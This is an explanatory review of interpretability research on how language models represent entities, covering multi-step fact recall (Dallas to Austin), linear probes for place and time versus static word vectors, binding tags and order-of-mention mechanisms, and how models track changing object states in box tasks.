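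A model can recognise a name without having the fact needed to answer a question about it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed 2024 model from Anthropic, where the researchers work. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. Several features that are active when the model has the answer were weakly active here, and they inhibited the features that lead it to decline. When the researchers suppressed the first group strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

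Anthropic also reported features for particular entities in Claude 3 Sonnet, an earlier closed model, including San Francisco and the chemist Rosalind Franklin. These features respond to images of the entity and to its name or description in many languages. Such a feature detects more than a name, but it could still depend on associations, because a description of Franklin is likely to contain words that often accompany her name, such as "DNA" and "X-ray".

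### From Dallas to Austin

A model that has only associations for Dallas might complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" because the words Dallas, capital and Austin often occur together. A model could instead work out that Dallas is in Texas, and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to examine how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence. They grouped related features by hand and traced the links between the groups. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and the word "capital" activated features that promote naming a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features together promoted "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut that bypassed Texas, so the model appears to use both routes.

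Because the graph describes a replacement model, the researchers tested it on the original model by pushing the activations of each group of features below zero. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model then named other state capitals. When the features for naming a capital were inhibited, the model's answer wasn't a capital.

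The most informative test replaced one state with another. The researchers first ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find the features that represented California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain this, because the prompt still contained "Dallas". The model used the state as a separate part of the computation, which could be exchanged while the rest stayed the same. Some replacements that were not U.S. states also worked, but the researchers had to activate their features more strongly, which suggests that this part of the computation normally takes a state as its input.

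Lindsey and colleagues chose the Dallas prompt as a success case, and they say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. Later work on similar questions makes it less likely that Dallas is an exception. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) covers 100 such prompts, half with a U.S. state as the intermediate step and half with a country. An automated method found a group of features for the intermediate step in 97 of them. Suppressing the group made the correct answer less probable, and doubling the group's strength made the answer more probable. In *ADAG* (2026), steering a cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" cut the probability of "Austin" to 52.7 per cent, and the next most probable outputs were "Oklahoma" and "Atlanta". The probability remaining on "Austin" could come from a shortcut or from Texas features outside the cluster.

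*MicroLens* (2026) found the same two steps, from city to state and from state to capital, in Gemma-3-4B-it, an open model. Replacing Texas with California at the token "Dallas" changed the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", but the same replacement at another token, where the state was just as readable, left the answer unchanged. In most of its errors, the model gave the state instead of the capital, such as "Florida" for Tampa.

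These experiments show that models use the fact that Dallas is in Texas, but not how they get from "Dallas" to "Texas". An association between two words that often occur together would be enough for that step, and models wouldn't need to know where in Texas Dallas is.

### A map or a list of countries

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, made the stronger claim that language models learn something like a literal map. They ran names such as "Caspian Sea" and "Cleopatra" through the Llama-2 models and saved the activation at the last token of each name. They then fitted linear probes to these activations to predict the latitude and longitude of places and the year in which historical figures died. Other datasets covered places in the United States and New York City, the release dates of songs, books and films, and the dates of news headlines.

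Gurnee and Tegmark scored the probes with R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. On held-out places around the world, R² rose from 0.88 for the smallest Llama-2 model to 0.91 for the largest, and on years of death it rose from 0.79 to 0.84. Nonlinear probes did little better. They concluded that the models learn more than "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" and have some of the basic ingredients of a world model.

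They also pointed out a way in which this could be wrong. Suppose a model has no map but does have one feature for being in France, another for being in Japan, and so on. A probe could then learn

latitude ≈ 46 × (in France) + 36 × (in Japan) + …

and place everything in France at the middle of France. The probe would have learned the geography of the countries from its training labels, while the model had only a list of countries.

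To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when training the probe. They measured the error for each place as the share of all places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than the place itself. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, leaving out the country raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164, which is much worse but still far better than chance. The probes tended to place the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. For historical figures, leaving out a century made almost no difference (0.119 against 0.115). Gurnee and Tegmark regard this as weak evidence that the model has learned the features itself, since it might have features for regions larger than a country.

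### The same probes on static vectors

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, asks how much of this a static word embedding can do, given that its vectors summarise only which words occur near each other. Barenholtz took 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures from Gurnee and Tegmark's data, kept their split into training and test items, and represented each name by the average of its words' vectors, which discards even word order.

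The static vectors reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 on coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 on year of death, depending on which of three published embeddings Barenholtz used. So fixed associations are enough to reach more than half of the score that the Llama-2 probes achieved. To see where this information might come from, Barenholtz looked for words whose vectors resemble those of places further east or west. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and western places were closer to the names of American universities, so these words give indirect clues to longitude.

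Such hints remain even when a text doesn't name the thing it describes. Barenholtz also tested stories in which a character feels one of twelve emotions but the word for that emotion never appears. Averaged static vectors assigned 41 to 51 per cent of the stories to the right emotion, compared with about 8 per cent for uniform guessing. A feature that responds to descriptions of Rosalind Franklin could in principle rely on vocabulary in the same way.

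Averaging the word vectors in a name can't distinguish between two people or places that share it. Barenholtz therefore added vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, which has one for each Wikipedia article. These are also static, and are trained on the words around links to the article and on the articles linked with it. Each vector belongs to one particular place or person, so the name has already been matched to an entity. Barenholtz also ran the probes on Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B, and closely reproduced the published scores for Llama. The table compares all of these on the items that have an entity vector. Where there are two numbers, the first is for latitude and the second for longitude. The correlations measure how well a probe orders places within their country, or people within their century, after subtracting the group averages.

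| | Places: R² | Within country | Median error (km) | Year of death: R² | Within century | Median error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 109 |
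| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 84 |

The entity vectors match Pythia's R² on coordinates and do about as well as Llama on year of death. But Pythia is more precise on places, with half the median error of the entity vectors. R² largely hides this difference because it depends so heavily on the largest errors.

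A probe can also reach a high R² from little more than the country of each place. Always guessing the average position of the places in the correct country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any of the models. Knowing only the century in which a person died gives an R² that rounds to 1.00, because the dates span nearly 2,800 years. Even Llama orders places poorly within countries. When Barenholtz replaced each of Llama's predictions with the average prediction for the true country, which discards all the within-country detail Llama's probe had found, R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and to 0.94 for longitude.

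### How much of the transformers' advantage is left

One reply is that Llama still does much better than averaged word vectors, with an R² 0.28 to 0.41 higher than GloVe's. Most of this gain comes from Llama's layers. The average of its input vectors for a name, before any layer has processed them, does only about as well as the static embeddings, so averaging over the pieces of a name doesn't explain the gain. The greater length of Llama's activations doesn't explain it either, since reducing them to the 300 dimensions of the static vectors lowers R² only from 0.88 to about 0.86.

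Barenholtz argues that the layers mostly improve the sorting of places into countries and people into centuries, which richer associations could also do. The results for place support this, but they also give evidence of finer structure. Barenholtz removed from Llama's activations everything that a linear map could predict from the country label, and trained a new probe on what remained. R² fell to almost zero, as expected, but the new probe ordered places within their countries with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, compared with 0.35 and 0.23 for the original probe. A probe trained on the whole world reduces its error most by getting the country right, so its ordering within countries understates what the activations contain. Also removing the associations that static word vectors carry beyond the country lowered the correlations only to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2-7B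 therefore seems to have some information about where places lie within a country that is not linearly available from averaged word vectors. It has hardly any such information about people within a century, where the corresponding correlation fell from 0.13 to 0.03.

The comparison with entity vectors also favours the static vectors, because Wikipedia2Vec is given the identity of each place or person, while Llama has to infer it from the name. The datasets also come from Wikipedia. Barenholtz acknowledges both points and offers the entity vectors only as proof that fixed associations can be enough once the right entity is known. Llama's lead over averaged word vectors gives some support to the idea that models represent entities. One explanation for the lead is that Llama's layers turn a name into something closer to the associations of one particular place or person. That would be a step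 towards identifying the entity, even if the resulting representation is not a map.

Leaving whole continents out of the probe's training data is a harder test than Gurnee and Tegmark's, which left out countries but kept their neighbours. Every representation scored below zero, meaning its predictions were worse than guessing the average position. Llama scored −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. This counts against a map that a linear probe can extend to new regions, but the test is severe because the probe must predict longitudes absent from its training data, and the probes in the earlier test already had trouble with distances. With whole periods left out, Llama scored 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while all the static vectors scored below zero. The transformers may therefore have a slightly better timeline than the static vectors, but still a weak one.

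Both transformers that Barenholtz tested date from 2023, and larger models may do better. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) has since fitted curved space and time features to Llama 2-7b, using places in the mainland United States and the release dates of songs, books and films. Barenholtz didn't analyse those two datasets, so it remains open how much of that structure static vectors would reproduce.

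A second reply is that a static embedding can't address causal evidence, because it has no output to change. Barenholtz agrees, and leaves aside the individual neurons that Gurnee and Tegmark also reported for space and time. The swap from Texas to California is causal evidence of this kind. It shows that the model uses the state to reach its answer, which no probe on static vectors could show. But showing that the model uses a representation doesn't establish what the representation contains. The Texas features could consist entirely of associations with Texas, and exchanging them for associations with California could still produce "Sacramento". The swap also tests which state a place is in, not its coordinates, and static vectors already carry that kind of coarse information.

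Barenholtz suggests testing items whose described location or date conflicts with the associations of their names. If a story says that Dallas is a fishing village in Norway, a probe that still outputs "Texas" is probably detecting the name's associations. The Dallas experiments changed the activations but not the text, so they don't show whether a model would use the location given in the story or the one associated with the name.

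## How do models keep several entities and their properties apart?

A model can learn in training that Dallas is in Texas. But if Alice lives in France and Bob lives in Thailand in a new story, the model can get those pairings only from the text, so it has to record them in its activations as it processes the story. If it recorded only a list of the four names, it would lose the binding between each person and country.

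### Matching tags

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model adds matching tags, called binding IDs, to an entity and its property. In a typical prompt, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the question is which city one of them lives in. On their account, the activations in LLaMA-30B, an open model from 2023, are sums:

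| Token | Activation |
|---|---|
| Alice | name(Alice) + s₁ |
| France | country(France) + t₁ |
| Bob | name(Bob) + s₂ |
| Thailand | country(Thailand) + t₂ |

The tags s₁ and t₁ are different vectors, but the model matches them. When asked about Bob, the model selects Thailand, the country whose tag matches s₂, and answers "Bangkok".

Nobody can observe a tag by itself, but the difference between two tags is easy to estimate. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the activations at the second country over many prompts and subtracted the average at the first country. The countries varied from prompt to prompt, so their own vectors roughly cancelled out, which left d = t₂ − t₁. Adding d at "France" and subtracting it at "Thailand" should then exchange the tags:

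France: country(France) + t₁ + d = country(France) + t₂

Thailand: country(Thailand) + t₂ − d = country(Thailand) + t₁

In the text, Bob still lives in Thailand, but "France" now has the tag that matches Bob's, so the model should answer "Paris". The same swap works on the names, using the difference between s₂ and s₁. The table shows how often the model gave the answer the text supports, corrected for its general preference for some answers.

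| Tags exchanged | Question about the first person (%) | Question about the second person (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100 |
| On the countries | 0 | 3 |
| On the names | 0 | 1 |
| On both | 97 | 99 |

A model choosing at random between the two cities would have been right about half the time, so accuracy near zero means the model consistently gave the other person's city. Swapping the tags on both the names and the countries made them match again and restored the correct answers. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. Feng and Steinhardt held the rest of the prompt's activations fixed during the swap, so the experiment shows what each activation stores but not how the model built it.

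The tags are also fairly independent of the task. With three pairs in a prompt, removing the differences between the tags reduced accuracy to 30 per cent, which is about chance. Putting them back raised it to 88 per cent. Using differences from a task about coloured shapes raised it to 71 per cent, and using those from a task that lists all the names before all the countries raised it to 87 per cent. Using random vectors instead left it at 31 per cent. The vector that marks the second of several shapes can also mark the second of several people, so it can't contain much about any particular shape or person.

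Weighted sums of tags also worked as tags if the tags on different pairs were far enough apart. When they were close together, LLaMA-13B confused the two people. This suggests that the tags form a continuous region of activation space, not a fixed set of labels. Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large LLaMA and Pythia model they tested, but in one question-answering task the model used a different mechanism. Their prompts had only two or three pairs.

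### Order of mention

In these prompts the first tag always belongs to the first pair, so a tag may record only order. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, tested this on lists of seven objects in seven boxes. One prompt put coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M, a map in Box H and so on, then ended with "Box Z contains the". They looked for the directions along which the activations at the box's letter in that final phrase varied most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, one direction separated the boxes by order of mention.

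They then moved the activation for Box Z along that direction in equal steps. After one step the model answered "stone" instead of "coffee", and after two steps "map". Further steps gave "map" again, then "string", "watch" and "meat", the last three items in the list. The model skipped the fourth item, "coat". According to Dai and colleagues, the model repeated one item and skipped another because each place in the order covers a range of values along the direction, so a step of fixed size can stay within one range or jump over the next.

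Order of mention differs from token position. When the researchers put filler such as "I will find out that" before the list, every box moved to a later token but kept its place in the order. The values along the order direction had almost no correlation with the filler's length. This agrees with another experiment by Feng and Steinhardt, in which altering the model's position information so that two names swapped places hardly changed the answers.

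A single number for order is enough when each entity has one property, but not when a text says both where Sean was born and where he now lives. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) generated texts in which each entity has several properties, and numbered both the entities and the relations by order of appearance. If a text says that Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, and then that Jose comes from Austin and lives in Berlin, Berlin belongs to entity 2 and relation 2. A linear regression recovered both numbers almost perfectly from the activation at the property word in a middle layer of Llama3-8B-Instruct, using only a few directions. Plotted along the two main directions, the activations formed a rough grid, with one axis for the entity and the other for the relation.

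To test whether the model uses the grid, the researchers moved the activation for a word such as "Berlin" to many points across it. They asked for the answer by analogy ("given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?") because the model could answer a direct question about where Jose is now living by copying whatever followed the same words earlier. The model's score for "Berlin" was highest when the activation was in the cell for entity 2 and relation 2, and it fell smoothly as the activation moved away. Equally strong changes along random directions had little effect. The results for Qwen3-8B were similar. The test texts were generated, though some were paraphrased to read more naturally, and a novel doesn't introduce each character's birthplace and home in a regular order.

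### Three ways to find the right pair

Order becomes unreliable in long lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that models combine it with two other kinds of information. Suppose the prompt is

"Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?"

The model could retrieve "tea" because it belongs to the fourth pair (a positional mechanism), because it is paired with "Tim" (a lexical mechanism), or through a pointer to the word "tea" itself (a reflexive mechanism). To separate these, the researchers ran a second prompt:

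"Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

They copied the activation at the last token of the second prompt into the first, in a layer where the model had found out which pair to look for but had not yet retrieved the answer. Each mechanism predicts a different result:

| Content of the copied activation | Predicted answer in the first prompt |
|---|---|
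| The second pair | jam |
| The pair with "Ann" | ale |
| A pointer to "pie" | pie |

The reflexive mechanism points to an answer that the model would appear to have already. Gur-Arieh and colleagues explain that this step is needed because attention only reaches backwards. When the model processes "Tim" in "Tim loves tea", it has not yet read "tea", so it can't store "tea" at "Tim" for later use in answering "Who loves tea?". It must first use "tea" to obtain a pointer to "Tim", and then follow the pointer.

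The researchers also tested whether the copied activation contained a pointer or the answer itself. They changed the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", a word absent from the first prompt. After the copy, the model did not output "cod", which is consistent with a pointer that had nothing to point to. When they copied the activation one layer later, after the model had retrieved the answer, it did output "cod".

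In lists of 20 groups, Gemma 2 2B relied almost entirely on order for the first and last groups. For groups in the middle, order alone accounted for only about 20 per cent of its answers, and the model relied more on the lexical and reflexive mechanisms. When its answers for these groups fitted none of the three mechanisms, many came from neighbouring groups. The reflexive mechanism dominated when the answer was the first item in a clause, and the lexical mechanism dominated when it was the last. The model used both for items in the middle of a clause.

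Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in a formula that gives each group i a score:

score(i) = w_pos × N(i; p, σ) + w_lex × [i = l] + w_ref × [i = r]

p, l and r are the groups indicated by the positional, lexical and reflexive information. N is a bell curve centred on p, whose width σ is greatest when p is in the middle. The square brackets equal 1 if the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise. The weights w_lex and w_ref also vary with the group. On held-out patching results, the formula's predicted probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's, where 1 means identical. A formula that always chose group p scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for giving every group equal probability.

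The earlier results on order are consistent with this, since they came mostly from shorter lists. The same mixture appeared in nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and persisted when the researchers put filler sentences between the groups. But with about 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism weakened and the order information for the first half of the list almost disappeared, except for the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

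### Entities held out of the estimate

If a tag is independent of the entity, a tag estimated from some entities should work on others. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested this in small networks they trained from scratch. Each input had the form "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", and the correct output was "tall". The training data used arbitrary tokens instead of words and paired them differently each time, so the network couldn't learn that Bob is usually tall.

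Using half of the entities, Li and Webb averaged the activations at the final token over inputs that ask about the first entity-property pair, and separately over inputs that ask about the second. On inputs about the other half, they subtracted one average from the activations and added the other. The network then gave the other entity's property in 100 per cent of cases, so these average vectors can't depend on the names used to calculate them. A plain feed-forward network without attention gave the same result.

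The result depended on the training data. When the data contained only five different tokens, the intervention changed 23 per cent of the answers. When each token appeared only as an entity or only as a property, it changed 44 per cent. In ordinary English, "Alice" is nearly always an entity and "tall" nearly always a property, but English also has a huge vocabulary and far more varied sentences, so it isn't clear how these percentages apply to language models. The experiment does show that a network can learn tags that apply to any entity if its training data make memorising particular words useless.

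### Two characters at one token

In all these accounts, a model stores information about an entity mainly at the tokens that describe it. Bogdan and Lindsey asked whether one token can also hold information about a second entity. They made 10,000 prompts, each describing eight story characters. Four sentences described each character and implied one of 15 traits, such as calm, brave or organised. For example, one character collects smooth stones and attracts people during storms. They recorded the activation in layer 45 of Qwen3-32B at the full stop of each sentence.

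An ordinary linear probe looks for a trait along one direction. But Alice's calmness might have one direction at her own tokens and another at the tokens about Bob. Bogdan and Lindsey therefore built a multi-slot probe, which learns several sets of directions and chooses between them:

α_e = softmax(R_e h)

p_e = softmax(α_e,₁ W₁h + α_e,₂ W₂h + … + α_e,K W_K h)

Here h is the activation, and p_e is the probability of each trait for character e. Each W, which the researchers call a slot, is a separate linear probe for the 15 traits. The router for character e, R_e, turns the activation into weights α that add up to 1. At a token about Bob, Alice's router can give more weight to one slot while Bob's router gives more to another. The researchers trained the slots and routers together to predict, at every full stop, the traits of all the characters introduced so far.

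Averaged over all characters and positions, the probe was right 29.7 per cent of the time with one slot, 47.0 per cent with two, and 56.3 per cent with four. Guessing would be right about 7 per cent of the time. Accuracy was almost perfect at a character's own tokens and high at the tokens about the next character. It then fell, except for the first character in the list, whose trait the probe could still read much later. Separate probes for every position and character gave a similar pattern, so it is less likely that the design of the multi-slot probe created it.

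The routers consistently used one slot for the character currently being described (the current-entity slot) and another for the previous character (the prior-entity slot). The two slots' weights had a correlation of only 0.11, so the slots read from mostly different directions. The slots also arranged traits differently. Two traits that are close together in one slot, such as "calm" and "patient", need not be close in the other, and the correlation between the two patterns of similarity was 0.34. Adding a second slot improved the probe by a similar amount in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and in the small Qwen3-0.6B.

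Bogdan and Lindsey then tested how the model uses the prior-entity slot. One prompt gave a trait each to Zed, Alice, Bob, Carol, David and Elaine, in that order ("Alice is tall. Bob is cool."), and asked who came after Alice. In a second version, Alice and Carol swapped places, so the correct answer was David. The researchers copied the activations for Bob's and David's sentences from the second version into the first. These sentences have the same words in both versions, and the relevant difference is which character came before them. The copy shifted the model's scores from "Bob" towards "David". The shift was larger when the researchers copied only the keys, which help determine how much attention each token receives, than when they copied only the values, which carry the information that attention retrieves. The model therefore seems to find the answer by attending to a token marked "the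 previous character is Alice".

The result was different when the model had to complete "The tall character is named". In this test, Alice and Carol exchanged traits, and copying the activations at their own tokens changed the answer. Copying the activations at Bob's and David's tokens had no effect, although a probe can decode from those activations that the previous character is tall.

Bogdan and Lindsey point out that the prior-entity slot can also cause people to mislabel a sparse autoencoder's latents if they rely on the text around the tokens where the latents are active. A latent for "the previous character is tall" would be active in sentences about Bob, Carol and many others, and might get a label that has nothing to do with height.

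### Two facts at one word

Some sentences require a model to complete two facts at a single token. In "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks," the word "food" completes both the fact that Alice prepares food and the fact that Bob consumes it. Both sentences contain the same two names and verbs, so a model that only tracked which words occur near "food" couldn't answer what Alice prepares. It needs to connect each person with the right verb and object.

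Bogdan and Lindsey gave models 400 prompts of this kind, four questions for each of 100 pairs of sentences. The models had to answer with their next word, without writing out any reasoning.

| Models | Weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Open | Barely above chance |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Open | Regular errors |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed | Regular errors |
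| Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | The most consistently correct |

A model could average 75 per cent accuracy without being able to do the task. If it recorded only that Bob consumes food and Alice consumes drinks, it would get those two questions right and, on average, guess one of the other two correctly.

Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence ("Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food"). They also did much better on "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where the model can store one fact at "Alice" and the other at "Bob". This supports the explanation that models struggle when they have to attach two facts to one token. But the test measures only output, and there is no matching evidence from the closed models' activations. Bogdan and Lindsey leave open whether Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro hold two bindings at "food" or put one at "food"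 and the other at the full stop. They also note that a model that reasons in writing can avoid the problem by first restating each fact as its own sentence.

### Is an order tag an entity or an address?

A tag that marks Bob and his country as the second pair helps the model find his country, but the tag doesn't represent Bob.

Several results suggest that order tags are addresses in this sense. In one test, Li and Webb compared "Alice friendly Bob tall Alice" with "Bob tall Alice friendly Alice". The correct output is "friendly" in both cases. When they copied the output of certain attention heads from the first input into the second, the network moved towards "tall", the property in the second input's first pair. If the heads had carried a representation of Alice, the answer should have stayed "friendly". They instead carried the position of Alice's property in the first input. Such a tag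 fails the standard of surviving rewording, because telling the same facts in a different order gives Alice a different tag.

Order information also appears when the text doesn't link objects to boxes. Dai et al. (2024) rewrote their lists so that the objects were no longer in the boxes, as in "I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E". The order values of objects and boxes still corresponded almost as closely as before. They concluded that the direction mainly encodes order, not the relation between an object and a box.

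However, the activations contain more than tags. The activation at "Alice" contains her name and a tag, and the activation at "France" contains the country and a matching tag. Together these could serve as the mental file that some theories of discourse suppose, with the tag as the file number. The file's contents would then be spread over the text, and the model would combine them only when a question requires it. This fits the finding in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) that, after a series of changes, the final token's activation has no consistent record of the overall state. The lexical mechanism doesn't need an order tag, since it finds a property through the name.

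Some evidence also suggests that the order direction counts distinct entities, not just clauses. Dai and colleagues repeated a clause such as "the PC is in Box Z" word for word, so that the third clause of a text contained either the second distinct box or the third. The direction still separated the two cases, so a repeated mention of Box Z didn't seem to count as a new box. But exact repetition is the easiest case. A stronger test would call a character "Alice", "the doctor" and "she", in sentences where other people also appear, and check whether all three mentions have the same tag. Bogdan and Lindsey's descriptions do refer to each character as "they" for several sentences, and the probe can read the trait throughout. However, the current-entity slot uses the same directions for every character, so reading a trait from it doesn't identify which character has that trait.

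*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) combines probes for individual properties with information about binding, meaning which property belongs to which entity. Dai and colleagues describe the method as extracting explicit logical propositions from activations. Probes for names and countries alone would give only an unsorted list of Alice, Bob, France and Thailand. Comparing the binding tags shows that Alice lives in France and Bob lives in Thailand. The propositions are only as reliable as the tags, so if order is as blurred in the middle of a long list as Gur-Arieh and colleagues found, a method that relied on order alone could well match a person with the country of someone adjacent in the list, even when every property probe is correct.

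## Does the representation of an entity follow changes in its state?

The lists that researchers use to study binding describe fixed states, such as Bob living in Thailand or the coffee being in Box Z. When a text reports that Bob has moved, a model can track the change in two ways. It can update its representation of Bob as soon as it processes the change, or it can leave the old representation as it was and work out where Bob lives now only when that information is needed. Both methods can give the right answer, so researchers have to examine the activations to tell which one a model uses.

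### Beakers and rooms

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) argued in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* that a model's representation of an entity does change when the entity's state changes. They studied BART and T5, in which an encoder reads the whole input and a decoder then writes a continuation. They fine-tuned both models on two kinds of text. One listed the contents of seven beakers of coloured liquid and gave instructions to pour, drain or mix them. The other was transcripts of a text game in which a player opens chests and picks up keys. They then used linear probes to predict, from the encoder's representations, which statements were true after the latest step, such as "the second beaker has 2 red".

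For the beakers, the probes used only the activations at the words that first described each beaker. Those words come before all the instructions, but an encoder lets early words attend to later ones. In the other language models in this section, words can't attend to later ones, so any update has to appear in the activations at a later word.

The probes got the full state right for about 75 per cent of the beakers and 95 to 97 per cent of the entities in the game. Assuming that nothing had changed would have been right for 63 per cent of the beakers and 74 per cent of the entities. In a causal test, Li and colleagues encoded one text that empties the first beaker and another that empties the second, then copied the second beaker's activations from the second text into the encoding of the first. The share of T5's continuations that made sense with both beakers empty rose from 38 to 75 per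 cent.

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, reanalysed the beaker results. Most of the beakers had not changed since the start. Many others ended up empty, which can be predicted from an instruction such as "drain the fourth beaker" without knowing what the beaker held before. These easy cases made up 87.6 per cent of the data, and the probe was right on 86.8 per cent of them. In the remaining cases, which require combining the original contents with the later instructions, it was right 3.1 per cent of the time. The causal test avoided unchanged beakers but still relied on emptied ones. It is good evidence that T5 uses a record that someone has drained a beaker, but little evidence that it can work out what a beaker holds after two pourings.

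In early work on board games, a GPT model trained on sequences of Othello moves learned to predict legal moves, and its predictions depended on an internal representation of the board. Kim and Schuster point out that we can't tell from such results whether language models track changes that a text describes in ordinary language.

### The box task

To remove the shortcuts, Kim and Schuster designed a task with seven boxes, a hundred possible objects and up to twelve operations. No operation empties a box outright, so the earlier text always matters. They tested only the models' output and found that GPT-3.5 could do the task to some extent, but GPT-3 could not.

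Tang, Zhao and colleagues looked inside open models that attempt a version of this task, in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* A shortened prompt might be:

"The key is in Box 0, the coat is in Box 1, the lamp is in Box 2. Put the ring into Box 1. Remove the lamp from Box 2. Move the key in Box 0 to Box 1. Box 1 contains the"

"Put" adds a new object, "remove" takes one away, and "move" takes an object out of one box and adds it to another. The correct answer here is the coat, the ring and the key.

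If the model keeps track of all the boxes throughout the prompt, a probe at the end of the prompt should find the contents of every box, whichever one the question is about. If the model gathers information only about the box in question, the probe should find only that box's contents. Tang and colleagues trained three sets of linear probes on the activation at the final "the". Each set had one probe for each of the hundred objects. The probe accuracies are for CodeLlama-13B and count only objects that the prompt mentions.

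| Probes | What each probe predicts | Correct output in the example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Which box the object is in, if any | Coat, ring and key: Box 1. Lamp: none | Below 0.3 (chance about 0.12) |
| Local | Whether the object is in the box in question | Coat, ring and key: yes. Lamp: no | Nearly 0.9 (chance about 0.5) |
| Mention | Whether the text has mentioned the object | All four: yes | High |

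The mention probes show that the activation carries information about objects in other boxes, but not about which box each object is in, at least not in a form that a linear probe can decode. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

The accuracy of the local probes overstates how well they perform, because most of the objects in a prompt are not in the box in question and a probe that nearly always outputs "no" will usually be right. The local probes found 63 per cent of the objects that were in the box, and 57 per cent of the objects they placed there belonged there. The researchers also trained similar probes earlier in the prompt, at the box number in each operation, such as the "1" in "Put the ring into Box 1", to see whether the model had worked out the new contents of that box by that point. These probes had almost the same accuracy, 88 per cent, but only 13 per cent of the objects they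 placed in the box were really there. So the model doesn't seem to update even the box that a sentence is about.

Tang and colleagues tested whether the model might still go through the changes in order after reading the question, one layer after another, and found no sign of this. In the example, Box 1 first holds the coat, then the coat and the ring, and finally all three objects. If the model worked through these states in sequence at the final "the", the first should be easiest to read in an early layer and the last in a late one. But probes trained for each earlier state could read it at about the same layers as the final state, though less accurately, which would be expected if they were picking up whatever the earlier states have in common with the final one.

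### A tag that removes an object everywhere

If models don't keep a running record of each entity's state, they must handle changes some other way. CodeLlama-13B handles "put" much as it handles the opening description. It binds the new object to the box and later finds it with the same kind of order tag. But it doesn't combine the new object with the original contents well. In prompts with one "put", it often named one or the other but seldom both.

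Removal is harder to study because its effect is the absence of a word. Tang and colleagues compared the model's score for an object with and without a sentence that removes it. Adding the sentence lowered the object's rank among the possible next words. The rank also fell, though by less, when the sentence removed the object from a box that the question wasn't about. If the removal had affected only the box it named, the rank should not have changed in that case.

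The researchers then trained a probe for every pair of box and object to classify whether the object was never in the box, is in it, or has been removed. In "Remove the lamp from Box 2", the probes detected the removal at both "lamp" and "2". To find out which one the model uses, the researchers erased the directions that the probes relied on, one layer at a time. When they erased them at "lamp" in an early layer, the model went back to naming the lamp. Erasing them at "2", even across many layers, had no effect on the model's answer about the lamp. Probes can therefore decode which object left which box at the box number, but the model's answer depends on a tag at the object's name, and that tag appears to apply to every box.

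In the original task this causes no errors, because each object is in only one box, so an object that leaves its box is nowhere. Now suppose that there are two coins:

"The coin is in Box 0, the ring and the coin are in Box 3. Remove the coin from Box 0. Box 3 contains the"

1. The opening sentence binds one coin to Box 0, and a ring and another coin to Box 3.
2. The removal sentence puts a tag on "coin", and the tag isn't limited to Box 0.
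3. At the question, the model gathers the objects bound to Box 3, which are the ring and the coin.
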